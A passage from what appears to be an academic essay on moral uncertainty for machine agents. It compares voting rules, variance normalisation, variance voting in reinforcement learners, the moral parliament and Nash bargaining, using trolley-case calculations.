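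Suppose Jason could offer B the job by phone or by email. If we count these as two options that every theory ranks equally, and score each option by subtracting the number of options ranked above it from the number ranked below it, A gets 0.4, C gets 0, and each version of B gets −0.2. By this scoring, Jason should now hire A, just because there are two ways of contacting B.

MacAskill replies by giving each option a size, or measure, and adding up the sizes of the options above and below it instead of counting them. The two ways of hiring B then share the size that hiring B had before, and C wins again. It remains open which measure is correct, but MacAskill thinks we have a good enough intuitive sense of how large an option is.

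Tarsney doubts that anyone can define such a measure in a principled way without absurd practical results. In Jason's case, the winner depends on the measure. If hiring A and hiring C have equal sizes, C wins when hiring B takes up less than 40 percent of the total, and A wins when it takes up more. It is hard to see what fact about the graduate could determine that percentage.

Sharing out the size also works only for exact copies. Suppose the trolley agent can throw the switch gently or roughly, and both theories rank the gentle way slightly higher. Even if these two options share a third of the total size equally, throwing the switch gently scores 0.17 and Push scores 0.13, so a trivial variation still changes the choice.

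Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, recommends another Condorcet method, the McKelvey uncovered set. When no pairwise votes are tied, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. In the trolley case, that is only Push, with or without the extra options. Tarsney thinks the rule mostly avoids the objection about changes of mind. It avoids the objection in Jane's case, where the permitted options change from A, B and D to A, C and D, and the view she now finds more credible ranks C first. But the rule permits all three of Jason's candidates, so he would still need another way to choose.

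Voting theorists often criticise the Borda rule because voters can gain by lying. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss this worry because theories can't misreport their rankings, but people in a survey can. If credences stood for shares of a population, the group that ranks Jason's candidates A, B, C could report B, A, C instead. B would then win with 1.2 points, which that group prefers to a win for C.

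### Theories that only permit or forbid

So far each theory has ranked all the options. Tarsney suggests that every moral theory must at least separate permissible options from impermissible ones, and some theories may do nothing else. An extreme libertarian, for example, might hold that morality consists entirely of prohibitions and that all acts that respect them are equally good. It is difficult to combine such theories with ones that rank options or give them numerical scores. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and compares three ways of handling it.

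Structural enrichment adds structure that the simpler theories lack. Suppose the deontologist forbids Push, permits Switch and Nothing, and makes no further distinctions. We could treat this as a ranking with a tie for first place. The Borda scores, with options above subtracted, are then 0.4 for Push, 0.4 for Switch and −0.8 for Nothing. But nothing in the prohibition justifies a gap of exactly three points between Switch and Push on the deontological ranking. Tarsney objects that enrichment invents information in this way.

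Structural depletion instead ignores any structure that some theories lack. If only permissions count, the agent is left with something like My Favourite Option, and Push wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Tarsney shows how much this can lose in an example with three equally credible theories and three choices. In each choice, one option is better by 1 on two theories, and the other is better by 10 on the third, with a different theory in the minority each time. Counting permissions always favours the option with the smaller gain, so the total gain is 2 on every theory, whereas the rejected options would have gained 10 on every theory.

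The third approach, multi-stage aggregation, combines similar theories first. Tarsney imagines Betty, who can save five people only by destroying a runaway truck along with its innocent driver and priceless art. She has credence 0.3 in a theory that counts only pleasure and 0.3 in one that also counts beauty.

| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 0.3 | −30 | −100 |
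| Pleasure and beauty | 0.3 | −230 | −100 |
| First deontological theory | 0.25 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Second deontological theory | 0.15 | Forbidden | Permitted |

If each theory's weight went to what it permits, destroying the truck would win by 0.55 to 0.45. But the first two theories share a scale, so Betty can add their weighted scores, which come to −78 for destroying the truck and −60 for doing nothing. She then gives their combined weight of 0.6 to doing nothing, which wins by 0.75 to 0.25.

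With many stages, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of which theories to combine first. Tarsney thinks a version with only two stages largely avoids this problem, and tentatively defends it as the least bad of the three approaches. Its first stage uses the stakes where they are available, but its second stage discards them. If the beauty of the art were worth 139 units instead of 200, the first two theories would narrowly favour destroying the truck. Their full 0.6 would then count towards destroying it, and that option would win by 0.85 to 0.15.

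### Theories that leave options unranked

A theory may also hold that some options are incomparable, for instance because no number of lives can be weighed against using a person as a means. Expected choiceworthiness needs a score from every theory, so if even a theory with a credence of 0.01 treats Push and Nothing as incomparable, the agent seems to have no average for comparing them. Few people can be certain that all such theories are false, so hardly any options would remain ranked. Tarsney discusses this worry as "infectious incomparability".

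One answer, as in prospectism, is to consider every way of filling in the gaps and rank one option above another only if it comes out ahead in all of them. With weighted sums, this limits the problem only if the missing scores are bounded. Otherwise, even a theory with a credence of 0.01 can reverse any comparison it leaves open.

The Borda rule has such a limit because a theory can give an option no more points than there are places below it. Suppose we add a theory that ranks none of the three trolley options and reduce the other credences in proportion. Push stays first as long as the new theory's credence is below 1/11, however we fill in its ranking.

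Another answer is to use only the theory's permissions. If Push and Nothing are incomparable on a theory, and neither is worse than any other option, the theory presumably permits both. It then adds the same amount to each in the second stage of Tarsney's method, so the choice between them depends on the other theories.

The agent could also accept some gaps. Riedener already accepts them for someone certain of such a theory, so it isn't absurd for substantial credence in one to produce them too. But it would be absurd for a tiny credence to remove every other comparison.

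### Writing a duty as a reward

A designer who trains an agent on rewards may hide these structural differences without noticing. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that good and bad come in degrees, so one good act can be better than another, and that there is a neutral point between them. On their account, right and wrong have no degrees and no neutral point, so an act is either right or wrong.

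Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward can't stand for rightness or wrongness because it is a number. It can represent how good or bad a step is in some respect, or perhaps the strength of a reason. Rightness depends on the whole policy. An action is morally right if it belongs to the policy that scores best on the moral reward.

A reward of −1 for theft therefore doesn't express a duty not to steal, because it makes two thefts twice as bad as one and lets a large enough gain elsewhere justify either. In Hal's case, it also gave waiting an hour a score of −0.4, as if a 0.4 chance of theft were 0.4 of a wrong. A theory that only permits or forbids acts implies none of this. Raising the penalty to −1,000 only increases the gain needed to justify a theft.

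Designers who want to represent such a duty could remove the policies it forbids before comparing the rest. They would first have to decide whether a small risk of violating the duty counts as a violation. Removing policies also gives the duty absolute priority, which is too much if the agent has only a modest credence in it. Designers could instead count the duty as one vote, weighted by the agent's credence in it, but this would bring in all the problems of voting.

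Many people think that murder is more wrong than lying, which suggests that wrongness comes in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik's framework can account for this by letting the reasons against an act vary in strength while keeping the final verdict all-or-nothing. They think giving each moral consideration its own reward is better than using a single number, because an act can then be good in one respect and bad in another. But they object to ranking those considerations in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation keeping the promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

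## Can scales be set by giving every theory an equal say?

Many theories not only rank options but also measure how much better one is than another. On the deontological scale in the double trolley case, the difference between Push and Switch is three times the difference between Switch and Nothing, and the Borda rule ignores this. The agent is missing only k, the number of people harmed that is equivalent to one deontological unit. One proposal is to choose k so that equally credible theories have equal influence over what the agent does.

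On this view, a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it, not on the units of its scores. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the principle of Proportional Say. MacAskill and colleagues show how easily a choice of units can violate it, using total and average utilitarianism, the pair in Hedden's population example. If an agent assumes that the two theories agree about worlds with only one inhabitant, the total view will determine the answer to almost every real question about population. The average view will dominate in the same way if the agent instead assumes that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people.

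Sepielli objects that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that if little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness is no guide to how theories really compare. They would equalise influence only between incomparable theories, where there is no fact about relative stakes for the agent to get wrong. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, suggests a second possible use. An agent who knows how two theories compare could still rescale them so that a high-stakes theory with very little credence doesn't decide everything.

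### Equal range and equal variance

Lockhart proposed treating the best available options as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Each option a then gets the score

Σᵢ pᵢ (Vᵢ(a) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the credence in theory i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are that theory's lowest and highest scores. This works like range voting, in which every voter gives each candidate a mark between 0 and 10.

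Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. With n options,

μᵢ = (1/n) Σₐ Vᵢ(a) and σᵢ² = (1/n) Σₐ (Vᵢ(a) − μᵢ)²,

and option a gets the score

Σᵢ pᵢ (Vᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ, σᵢ² and σᵢ are the mean, variance and standard deviation of theory i's scores. If a theory scores every option equally, both rules divide by zero, but the agent can leave that theory out because it has no bearing on the choice.

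In the double trolley case, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the rescaled scores are as follows.

| Option | Range: utilitarian | Range: deontological | Range: total | Variance: utilitarian | Variance: deontological | Variance: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.05 |
| Switch | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.45 |

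Both rules choose Switch, whereas the Borda rule chose Push. Multiplying the deontological row by ten would make no difference, because its range and standard deviation would also grow tenfold.

Each rule implies a value of k. The utilitarian range is 9 and the deontological range is 4, so equal range sets k at 2.25. The standard deviations are 4.03 and 1.70, so equal variance sets it at 2.37. Sepielli and the economist Amartya Sen both complained that equal range is arbitrary. Sepielli asked why not equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum, which would make k 2.0. A rule suggested by Sen amounts to equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean, which would make it 2.43. Switch is best for any k between 0.5 and 12, so the trolley agent can use any of these rules.

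### The case for variance

Equal range and equal variance give different results when theories spread their scores differently. Suppose there are 100 options. An absolutist theory scores the 50 permitted options at 1 and the 50 forbidden ones at 0. A utilitarian theory scores one option at 1, one at −1 and the other 98 very close to 0. Under equal range, a forbidden act is as bad as a loss of 2 utilitarian units, the distance between the two extremes. Under equal variance, it is as bad as a loss of only 0.28. If there were a million options, still with only two extremes and half of them forbidden, equal range would still give 2, but equal variance would give about 0.003.

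MacAskill and colleagues use a case of this kind against Lockhart. Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer. She has a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. If she equalises the two theories' ranges over all possible options, lying becomes as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony, so she must tell the truth. This would hold even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

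Sepielli's and Sen's alternatives have a different defect. Suppose one theory rates most options as nearly the best possible and a few as terrible, and a second theory is its mirror image. Equalising the distance from mean to maximum gives the first theory far more influence than the second, and equalising the distance from minimum to mean does the reverse. Equalising the range or the variance treats the two theories alike.

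Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. One starts from the observation that a theory has no influence if it is indifferent between all the options. A theory's scores for n options can be plotted as a point in n-dimensional space, where the indifferent theories form a straight line. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has. For the utilitarian row, the nearest point on the line scores every option at −4.33, the row's mean, and the distance to it is √(3.33² + 2.33² + 5.67²), or about 6.98. For the deontological row, the distance is about 2.94. The ratio is 2.37, the same k as before, because this distance is always proportional to the standard deviation.

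The argument depends on measuring distance as the length of a straight line. If we instead measure it by the largest difference on any single option, equal distance means equal range. If we add up the differences on all the options, equal distance means an equal average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance partly because it treats every direction in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the correct choice.

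Their other argument measures influence by what a little extra credence in a theory would achieve:

1. Start with an agent that could have any mixture of credences, so that its overall preference between options A and B could go either way.
2. Add a tiny amount of credence in theory i. This reverses the agent's preference only if the preference was very weak and opposed to theory i's. The chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between A and B on theory i.
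3. The improvement from a reversal, by theory i's standard, is that same gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared.
4. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is proportional to the theory's variance. So the same extra credence achieves the same improvement for every theory only if their variances are equal.

In the trolley case, the squares of the utilitarian gaps (1, 8 and 9) add up to 146, and the squares of the deontological gaps (3, 1 and 4) add up to 26. The square root of 146/26 is again 2.37. If we leave out step 3 and count only the chance of a reversal, the argument supports equalising the average gap instead, which makes k 2.25.

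The argument assumes that the agent starts out treating all options alike, and that the chance of facing one option doesn't depend on which others are available. Real options rarely meet the second condition. For example, an agent seldom finds a railway switch without a railway. Both arguments give some reason to prefer variance to range for an agent that has already decided to equalise influence, but they don't show that an agent should equalise influence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by one of the collaborators on this work, is less favourable and says that the search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense.

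### Which options count

Variance depends on how we list the options. If we split doing nothing into standing still and walking away, k rises from 2.37 to 2.60. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options and two theories, each with a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theory with the larger variance loses influence after rescaling, although nothing morally important has changed. Equal range avoids this problem because repeating a score doesn't change the highest or lowest score.

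As with the Borda rule, they solve this by giving each option a measure, which weights the option's score in the mean and variance. Copies of an option then have no effect. A measure also helps with theories that have no best or worst option, such as a utilitarianism on which adding happy people always makes the world better. These theories have no finite range, but they can have a finite variance if extreme options have a small enough measure.

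It is harder to say what the measure should be. The choice of measure makes little difference in the double trolley case. If Push and Switch have equal measures, the agent pushes the man only if Nothing has less than about 0.4 percent of the total. But the measure could change the decision in a case closer to the boundary.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the agent's prior credences, the probabilities it would give to facing each option before it had any evidence. If the agent used its current credences, k would change as it learned about the world, and the agent could expect to regret choices it now thinks right. They accept that people with different priors may get different exchange rates. A designer who uses this method must give the machine a prior, perhaps based on the situations it will probably meet, and that prior helps determine how much harm counts as equal to a broken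 rule.

### Theories with little at stake

The agent can calculate variance over only the options it currently has (narrow normalisation) or over all the situations it might face (broad normalisation). Narrow normalisation can't account for one situation mattering more than another.

In a simpler trolley case, the agent can only throw the switch, which hits two people, or do nothing. The credences are reversed, so utilitarianism has 0.4 and deontology 0.6. With just two options, narrow normalisation gives every theory's preference the same strength, so doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.4 whether the trolley is heading for three people or ten thousand.

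Now suppose the agent knows it will face three people on the main track nine times out of ten, and ten people otherwise. If it averages each theory's variance across these two situations, k is about 2.7 in both. With three people on the track, the utilitarian case for throwing the switch is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the deontological case against it is 0.6 × 2.7 = 1.6, so the agent does nothing. With ten people, the utilitarian case rises to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the agent throws the switch.

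Narrow normalisation can also magnify a trivial complaint. In the double trolley case, the agent might also have some credence in a theory concerned only with property, on which burglary would score −10 and using the railway's switch without permission scores −0.001. Rescaling makes that −0.001 count as much as ten deaths do on the utilitarian theory. If the property theory has a credence of 0.3 and the other credences are reduced in proportion, Push scores 0.18, Switch −0.07 and Nothing −0.10, so the agent pushes a man in front of a trolley to avoid a minor trespass. If the trespass had scored exactly 0, the property theory would have had no influence and the agent would have thrown the switch.

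MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless lean towards the narrow version, mainly because people can survey the options in front of them but can't easily tell how an option ranks among all possible ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who include two of the same philosophers, favour the broad version because it lets stakes vary between situations and avoids one kind of inconsistency across successive choices. They see the broad version as a standard for what is right, which need not be easy to use. It seems better for a machine, since designers can simulate thousands of situations and calculate the average.

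Even broad normalisation gives every theory the same overall spread, including one on which nothing anyone does matters very much. This equal spread also prevents fanaticism. When the theory on which tampering with railway equipment is a terrible wrong had a credence of 0.01, maximising expected choiceworthiness led the agent to push the man. Under equal variance, Switch still wins, with a score of 0.49 to −0.04 for Push. Those scores wouldn't change if the railway theory's penalty were a million times larger, or if any theory were replaced with an amplified version of itself.

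Szabo and colleagues think that giving every theory equal variance discards information about the stakes. International law prohibits torture whatever the consequences, and they consider the enormous stakes of such duties part of the moral theories themselves, so we can't simply normalise them away. Their objection is convincing when an agent can compare the theories. If we have good reason to think that far more is at stake on one theory than on another, equalising them discards that knowledge. When the theories are truly incomparable, the agent has no such knowledge to lose, and equal variance is a reasonable way to decide.

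### Theories that supply different kinds of information

An agent may have to combine all these kinds of theory at once. Some may share a scale, others may have scales of their own, and others may give only a ranking. One natural procedure works in stages:

1. Maximise expected choiceworthiness within each group of theories that share a scale.
2. Combine the results with the other interval-scale theories by equalising variance.
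3. Combine that result with the ordinal theories by the Borda rule.

MacAskill and colleagues reject this procedure because of the following example.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal theory | 4/9 | First | Second | Third |
| Interval-scale theory X | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Interval-scale theory Y | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

X and Y share a scale, so the agent combines them first. C comes out slightly ahead, and the pair's full weight of 5/9 goes to the order C, B, A, so C wins. Now suppose the agent gives up X and raises its other credences in proportion. The ordinal theory then has 4/7 and Y has 3/7, so A wins. Losing confidence in X has led the agent to choose the option that X ranks first, which violates Updating Consistency.

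They therefore suggest, very tentatively, that the agent should combine all the theories in one step. The agent gives each ordinal theory Borda scores and rescales them to have the same variance as the scores of the interval-scale theories. It rescales theories that share a scale together, as one set of scores, to preserve the comparisons between them. It then adds up the scores, weighted by its credence in each theory. In the example, A now scores 0.41, B scores 0 and C scores −0.41, and A still wins if the agent gives up X.

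In the double trolley case, the deontologist may only be able to rank the options. Under this procedure, Push then scores 0.01, Switch 0.35 and Nothing −0.35, so the agent still throws the switch. The agent can therefore identify the compromise by knowing the size of the gaps between options on only one of the two theories.

Tarsney found that factual uncertainty can bring the problem back. Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. A second theory agrees with the first in one state of the world and reverses the order in another, which the agent thinks slightly more likely. The second theory's expected scores are 8, 10 and 12. Equalising variance stretches these small differences until they match the first theory's, and C wins. If the agent then rules out the state in which both theories favour A, and adjusts its other credences in proportion,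 A wins.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the agent should rescale a theory's scores for outcomes before averaging over the facts, so that 8, 10 and 12 stay close together. This requires the agent to treat every theory as neutral about risk, even one on which caution is right. They accept this drawback because they regard attitudes to risk as part of rationality, not morality.

### Variance voting in a learning agent

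Philosophers had applied equal variance to single choices. In 2021 Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it to an agent that makes a series of choices, and called the result variance voting. It works as follows:

1. For each theory i, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the total score it can expect by that theory's standard if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy.
2. In every state, it calculates the mean μᵢ(s) and the variance of these values across the available actions.
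3. It averages each theory's variances over the states it actually visits, which gives a single σᵢ² for the theory.
4. In state s, it takes the action with the highest total of pᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ across theories.
5. This choice changes the policy, so the agent updates its values and variances and repeats the process.

In step 1, each theory's values must be calculated for the policy the agent will actually follow. Q-learning, a standard method, instead assumes that the agent will next take the action that theory i rates best. Ecoffet and Lehman show the resulting error in a case where the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Under Q-learning, the utilitarian values for lying were calculated as if a push would follow. The deontological values then outweighed the utilitarian ones at the next step, so the agent often lied and didn't push. That is worse than not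 lying at all by the deontological standard and no better by the utilitarian one. Using the shared policy removed this error, apart from small training instabilities.

Once the variances settle, the agent is maximising an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight of pᵢ/σᵢ on each theory. It therefore never prefers an action to one that dominates it, but it can't choose a policy where the Pareto front curves inward. The variances may not settle, because they depend on which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which taking either action leads to a state that raises the variance of the theory favouring that action. That theory loses influence, so the agent switches to the other action. The other theory's variance then rises, and the agent switches back. They suggest that an agent able to randomise would settle on taking each action half the time.

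The tests of variance voting used small grids with 1 to 10 people on the main track. In the double trolley case, the agent threw the switch when its credences in the two theories were fairly close, and did so over a wider range of credences as the number of people rose. In a version with only a switch, multiplying the deontological scores by ten changed the behaviour of an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness but had no effect on variance voting.

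A simplified calculation shows why the number of people matters. If we ignore the moves across the grid and average the utilitarian variance over crowds of 1 to 10, k is about 1.34. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent should throw the switch when at least three people are on the main track and do nothing otherwise. These experiments show that the method can work in a learning agent, but each used a single training run with two simple theories. The method also rescales expected values, so it is open to Tarsney's objection.

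### An option that neither theory favours

The most troubling result comes from a trolley case with one person on the side track. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent an extra option called doomsday, which harms a very large number of people. Both theories rank it worst and the agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have thrown the switch.

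We can reproduce this by hand with ten people on the main track and credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Total without doomsday | Total with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.73 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 | – | −1.41 |

Without the doomsday option, the utilitarian standard deviation is 4.5 and the deontological one is 0.5, so k is 9. The utilitarian case for the switch is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and the deontological case against it is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 139 and 4.5, so k rises to about 31. The utilitarian case is still 5.4, but the deontological case is now 12.4. The agent therefore rejects the switch, and nine more people are harmed, because of an added option that both theories condemn.

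Averaging over different crowds, as the trained agent does, doesn't solve the problem. By the same simplified calculation, the agent throws the switch for five or more people without doomsday, but only for 22 or more with it. Equal range also fails here, since it would raise k from 9 to about 30.

Designers could delete dominated options before calculating the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this is fragile, because a third theory that favours doomsday would bring it back into the calculation, even with very little credence. Designers could also give doomsday a small measure, but in the hand calculation that measure would have to be below about 0.04 percent to restore the original choice.

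Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent averages only over states it visits, so a change in its surroundings can change its exchange rate. Broad normalisation over a fixed set of situations would at least stop the choice from changing when someone installs a doomsday button, because the set would contain such buttons whether or not one was present. But designers would still have to decide whether the set should include doomsday, and in this case their decision determines whether the trolley hits one person or ten.

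Later work on moral uncertainty in machines has tended to avoid normalisation. Kolker and colleagues rank theories by priority, and Szabo and colleagues assume a common scale. Szabo and Modgil change the credences instead, which sent their robot to the patient although both theories favoured saving the insulin. Normalising the theories to equal variance would have prevented that result. Because the robot had only two rooms to choose from, both theories would have scored the insulin room at 1 and the patient's room at −1, so shifting credence between them could not have reversed the order.

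## Can theories bargain over a policy?

Equal variance supplies an exchange rate before the agent compares any policies. But people who disagree often compromise without one, because each only needs to know which deals they would prefer to no deal. A morally uncertain agent could imagine such a negotiation between representatives of its theories, and then do what they would agree to.

### The moral parliament

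In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, according to *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021).

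In the double trolley case, the parliament might have 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 deontological ones. Under majority rule, the 60 could vote for Push and ignore the other 40. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. If each side votes for its favourite, the delegates expect a 0.6 chance of Push and a 0.4 chance of Nothing, which has the value vector (−4.6, −2.4). Both sides prefer Switch, at (−2, −1), to this lottery, so they have a reason to vote for it together.

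Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Her most credible theory, at 0.4, counts only human welfare and favours the pie, so My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, because her total credence in theories that permit it is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry.

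They can only estimate this result, because the model has no rule for which deal the delegates will make when several would suit everyone. They concede that a complete set of rules may be about as hard to find as an ideal system of government. Bostrom's trick also does nothing when no compromise exists. If the trolley agent couldn't throw the switch, the delegates would vote 60 to 40 for Push, giving the majority everything it wanted.

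### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and use a formula from economics. In 1950, John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. As Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

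- Rescaling a bargainer's scores doesn't change the agreement.
- No attainable outcome dominates the agreement.
- Bargainers with the same scores and the same disagreement score do equally well.
- Removing an outcome that the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version, in which more credence in a theory gives its representative more bargaining power. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

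(V₁(π) − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂(π) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (Vₙ(π) − dₙ)^pₙ,

where dᵢ is theory i's score at the disagreement point and pᵢ is the agent's credence in the theory. Only policies that give every theory at least its disagreement score are eligible.

The formula needs no exchange rate between theories. Adding a constant to one theory's scores changes Vᵢ and dᵢ equally, so the gain stays the same. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so the order of the policies stays the same. The solution is also undominated if some policy gives every theory a positive gain. A policy that dominated it would have gains at least as large for every theory and larger for at least one, so its product would be higher. Splitting a theory into two identical versions has no effect, because their exponents add up to the original credence.

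Suppose that if bargaining fails in the double trolley case, each theory determines the choice with probability equal to its credence. The disagreement point is then the lottery that Bostrom's delegates expected, at (−4.6, −2.4).

| Option | Utilitarian gain | Deontological gain | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 3.6 | −1.6 | Not eligible |
| Switch | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.03 |
| Nothing | −5.4 | 2.4 | Not eligible |

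Switch has the largest product of gains, and no lottery has a larger one. For example, a lottery with a 0.9 chance of Switch and a 0.1 chance of Push has gains of 2.7 and 1.1 and a product of 1.89. Multiplying the deontological row by ten raises the product for Switch to 5.10, but it raises every other product by the same factor.

Bargaining still implies an exchange rate between the theories' scores, but the rate depends on the gains available in the case at hand. When lotteries are available, the bargaining solution also maximises a weighted sum of the scores, in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its gain. For Switch, the weights are 0.6/2.6 and 0.4/1.4. Dividing each weight by the theory's credence leaves 1/2.6 and 1/1.4, so one deontological unit counts as much as 2.6/1.4, or about 1.86, people harmed.

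### What happens if the theories can't agree?

The designer has to choose a disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Two companies in a negotiation know roughly what that outcome would be, but there is no such fact for ethical theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention several possible disagreement points, and the choice among them can determine which policy is selected.

| If bargaining fails | Disagreement point | Solution |
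|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen theory dictates | (−4.6, −2.4) | Switch |
| Every theory gets its worst available score | (−10, −4) | Switch |
| The agent does nothing | (−10, 0) | Nothing |

In the last row, the deontological theory already has its best score, so its representative has no reason to accept anything else. The agent would let the trolley hit ten people even if its credence in deontology were 0.001. Making inaction the default, though natural for a machine, gives a veto to any theory that ranks inaction first.

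The first two rows give the same result here but would differ at other credences. With a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism, the agent would still throw the switch under the second disagreement point. Under the first, the utilitarian representative would have a stronger position, and the solution would be a lottery with a 0.43 chance of Push and a 0.57 chance of Switch.

Using the worst available scores also means that adding a terrible option can move the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, a grant-maker who receives three reasonable proposals and a fourth for injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. The fourth proposal is dominated, so receiving it shouldn't affect his choice among the others. Taking the worst scores over only the undominated options avoids this problem. Expected choiceworthiness can also avoid it by normalising scores over undominated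 options, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an advantage of bargaining.

With only two undominated options, the method often can't find a compromise. If the trolley agent couldn't throw the switch, both of the first two disagreement points would give a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Push and a 0.4 chance of Nothing, however many people were in danger. Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90 percent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, but has a credence of 0.1 that it is seriously wrong. If a randomly chosen theory would dictate the choice when bargaining fails, the bargaining solution is to eat meat with a probability of 0.9. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would probably mean refraining.

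Newberry and Ord think that a parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises, because it can select options in a dent in the Pareto front. For Nash bargaining, this is true only if the agent can't randomise. Take the altered trolley case, in which an option scoring (−2, −3.8) replaces Switch, and use the worst available scores as the disagreement point. Push and Nothing each leave one theory with no gain, so the product of the theories' gains is 0 for both, while the replacement's product is 1.83. But the lottery between Push and Nothing has a product of 3.32, so an agent that can randomise should choose the lottery.

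### Does bargaining prevent fanaticism?

Multiplying a theory's scores by a million doesn't change the Nash solution, so a theory can't dominate the decision just because its scores are enormous. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that every bargainer has to accept the agreement, so the agent is unlikely to choose an option that only one improbable theory favours. However, the same requirement lets an improbable theory block an option that all the others favour.

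Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.01 in the theory on which tampering with railway equipment is a terrible wrong, and follows a randomly chosen theory if bargaining fails. No theory ranks Switch first, so the railway theory's disagreement score is 0, the best it can get. Its representative would therefore reject any agreement that gives Switch a chance. No other agreement is better for both main theories than failing to agree, so the agent is left with roughly a 0.6 chance of Push and a 0.4 chance of Nothing. This would be true even if the agent's credence in the railway theory were one in a billion.

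The result is much better if every theory gets its worst score when bargaining fails. The railway theory can then gain from an agreement, and the solution is to throw the switch with probability 0.97 and push the man with probability 0.03.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when an improbable theory's preferred option is chosen over the only alternative. The danger arises when failing to agree would be disastrous according to the more probable theory but only slightly bad according to its rival. Suppose the more probable theory ranks its preferred option 1 unit above the other option, and ranks that other option 1,000 units above disagreement. Suppose also that the rival ranks disagreement no lower than the option it opposes. The rival's preferred option is then chosen if the credence in the rival is above about 0.1 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether real cases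 meet this condition.

Greaves also points out that the method gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a theory that scores all outcomes equally. That theory's gain is always 0, so every product is 0. The agent could leave the theory out, but a theory with even the slightest preference would still have the full bargaining power its credence allows.

### Is bargaining better than expected choiceworthiness?

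In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that it was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, in which the agent normalises the theories' scores. One reason was that results can depend on whether the agent bargains over one choice or many together. The other concerned risk. Maximising the weighted product is equivalent to maximising

p₁ log(V₁(π) − d₁) + … + pₙ log(Vₙ(π) − dₙ).

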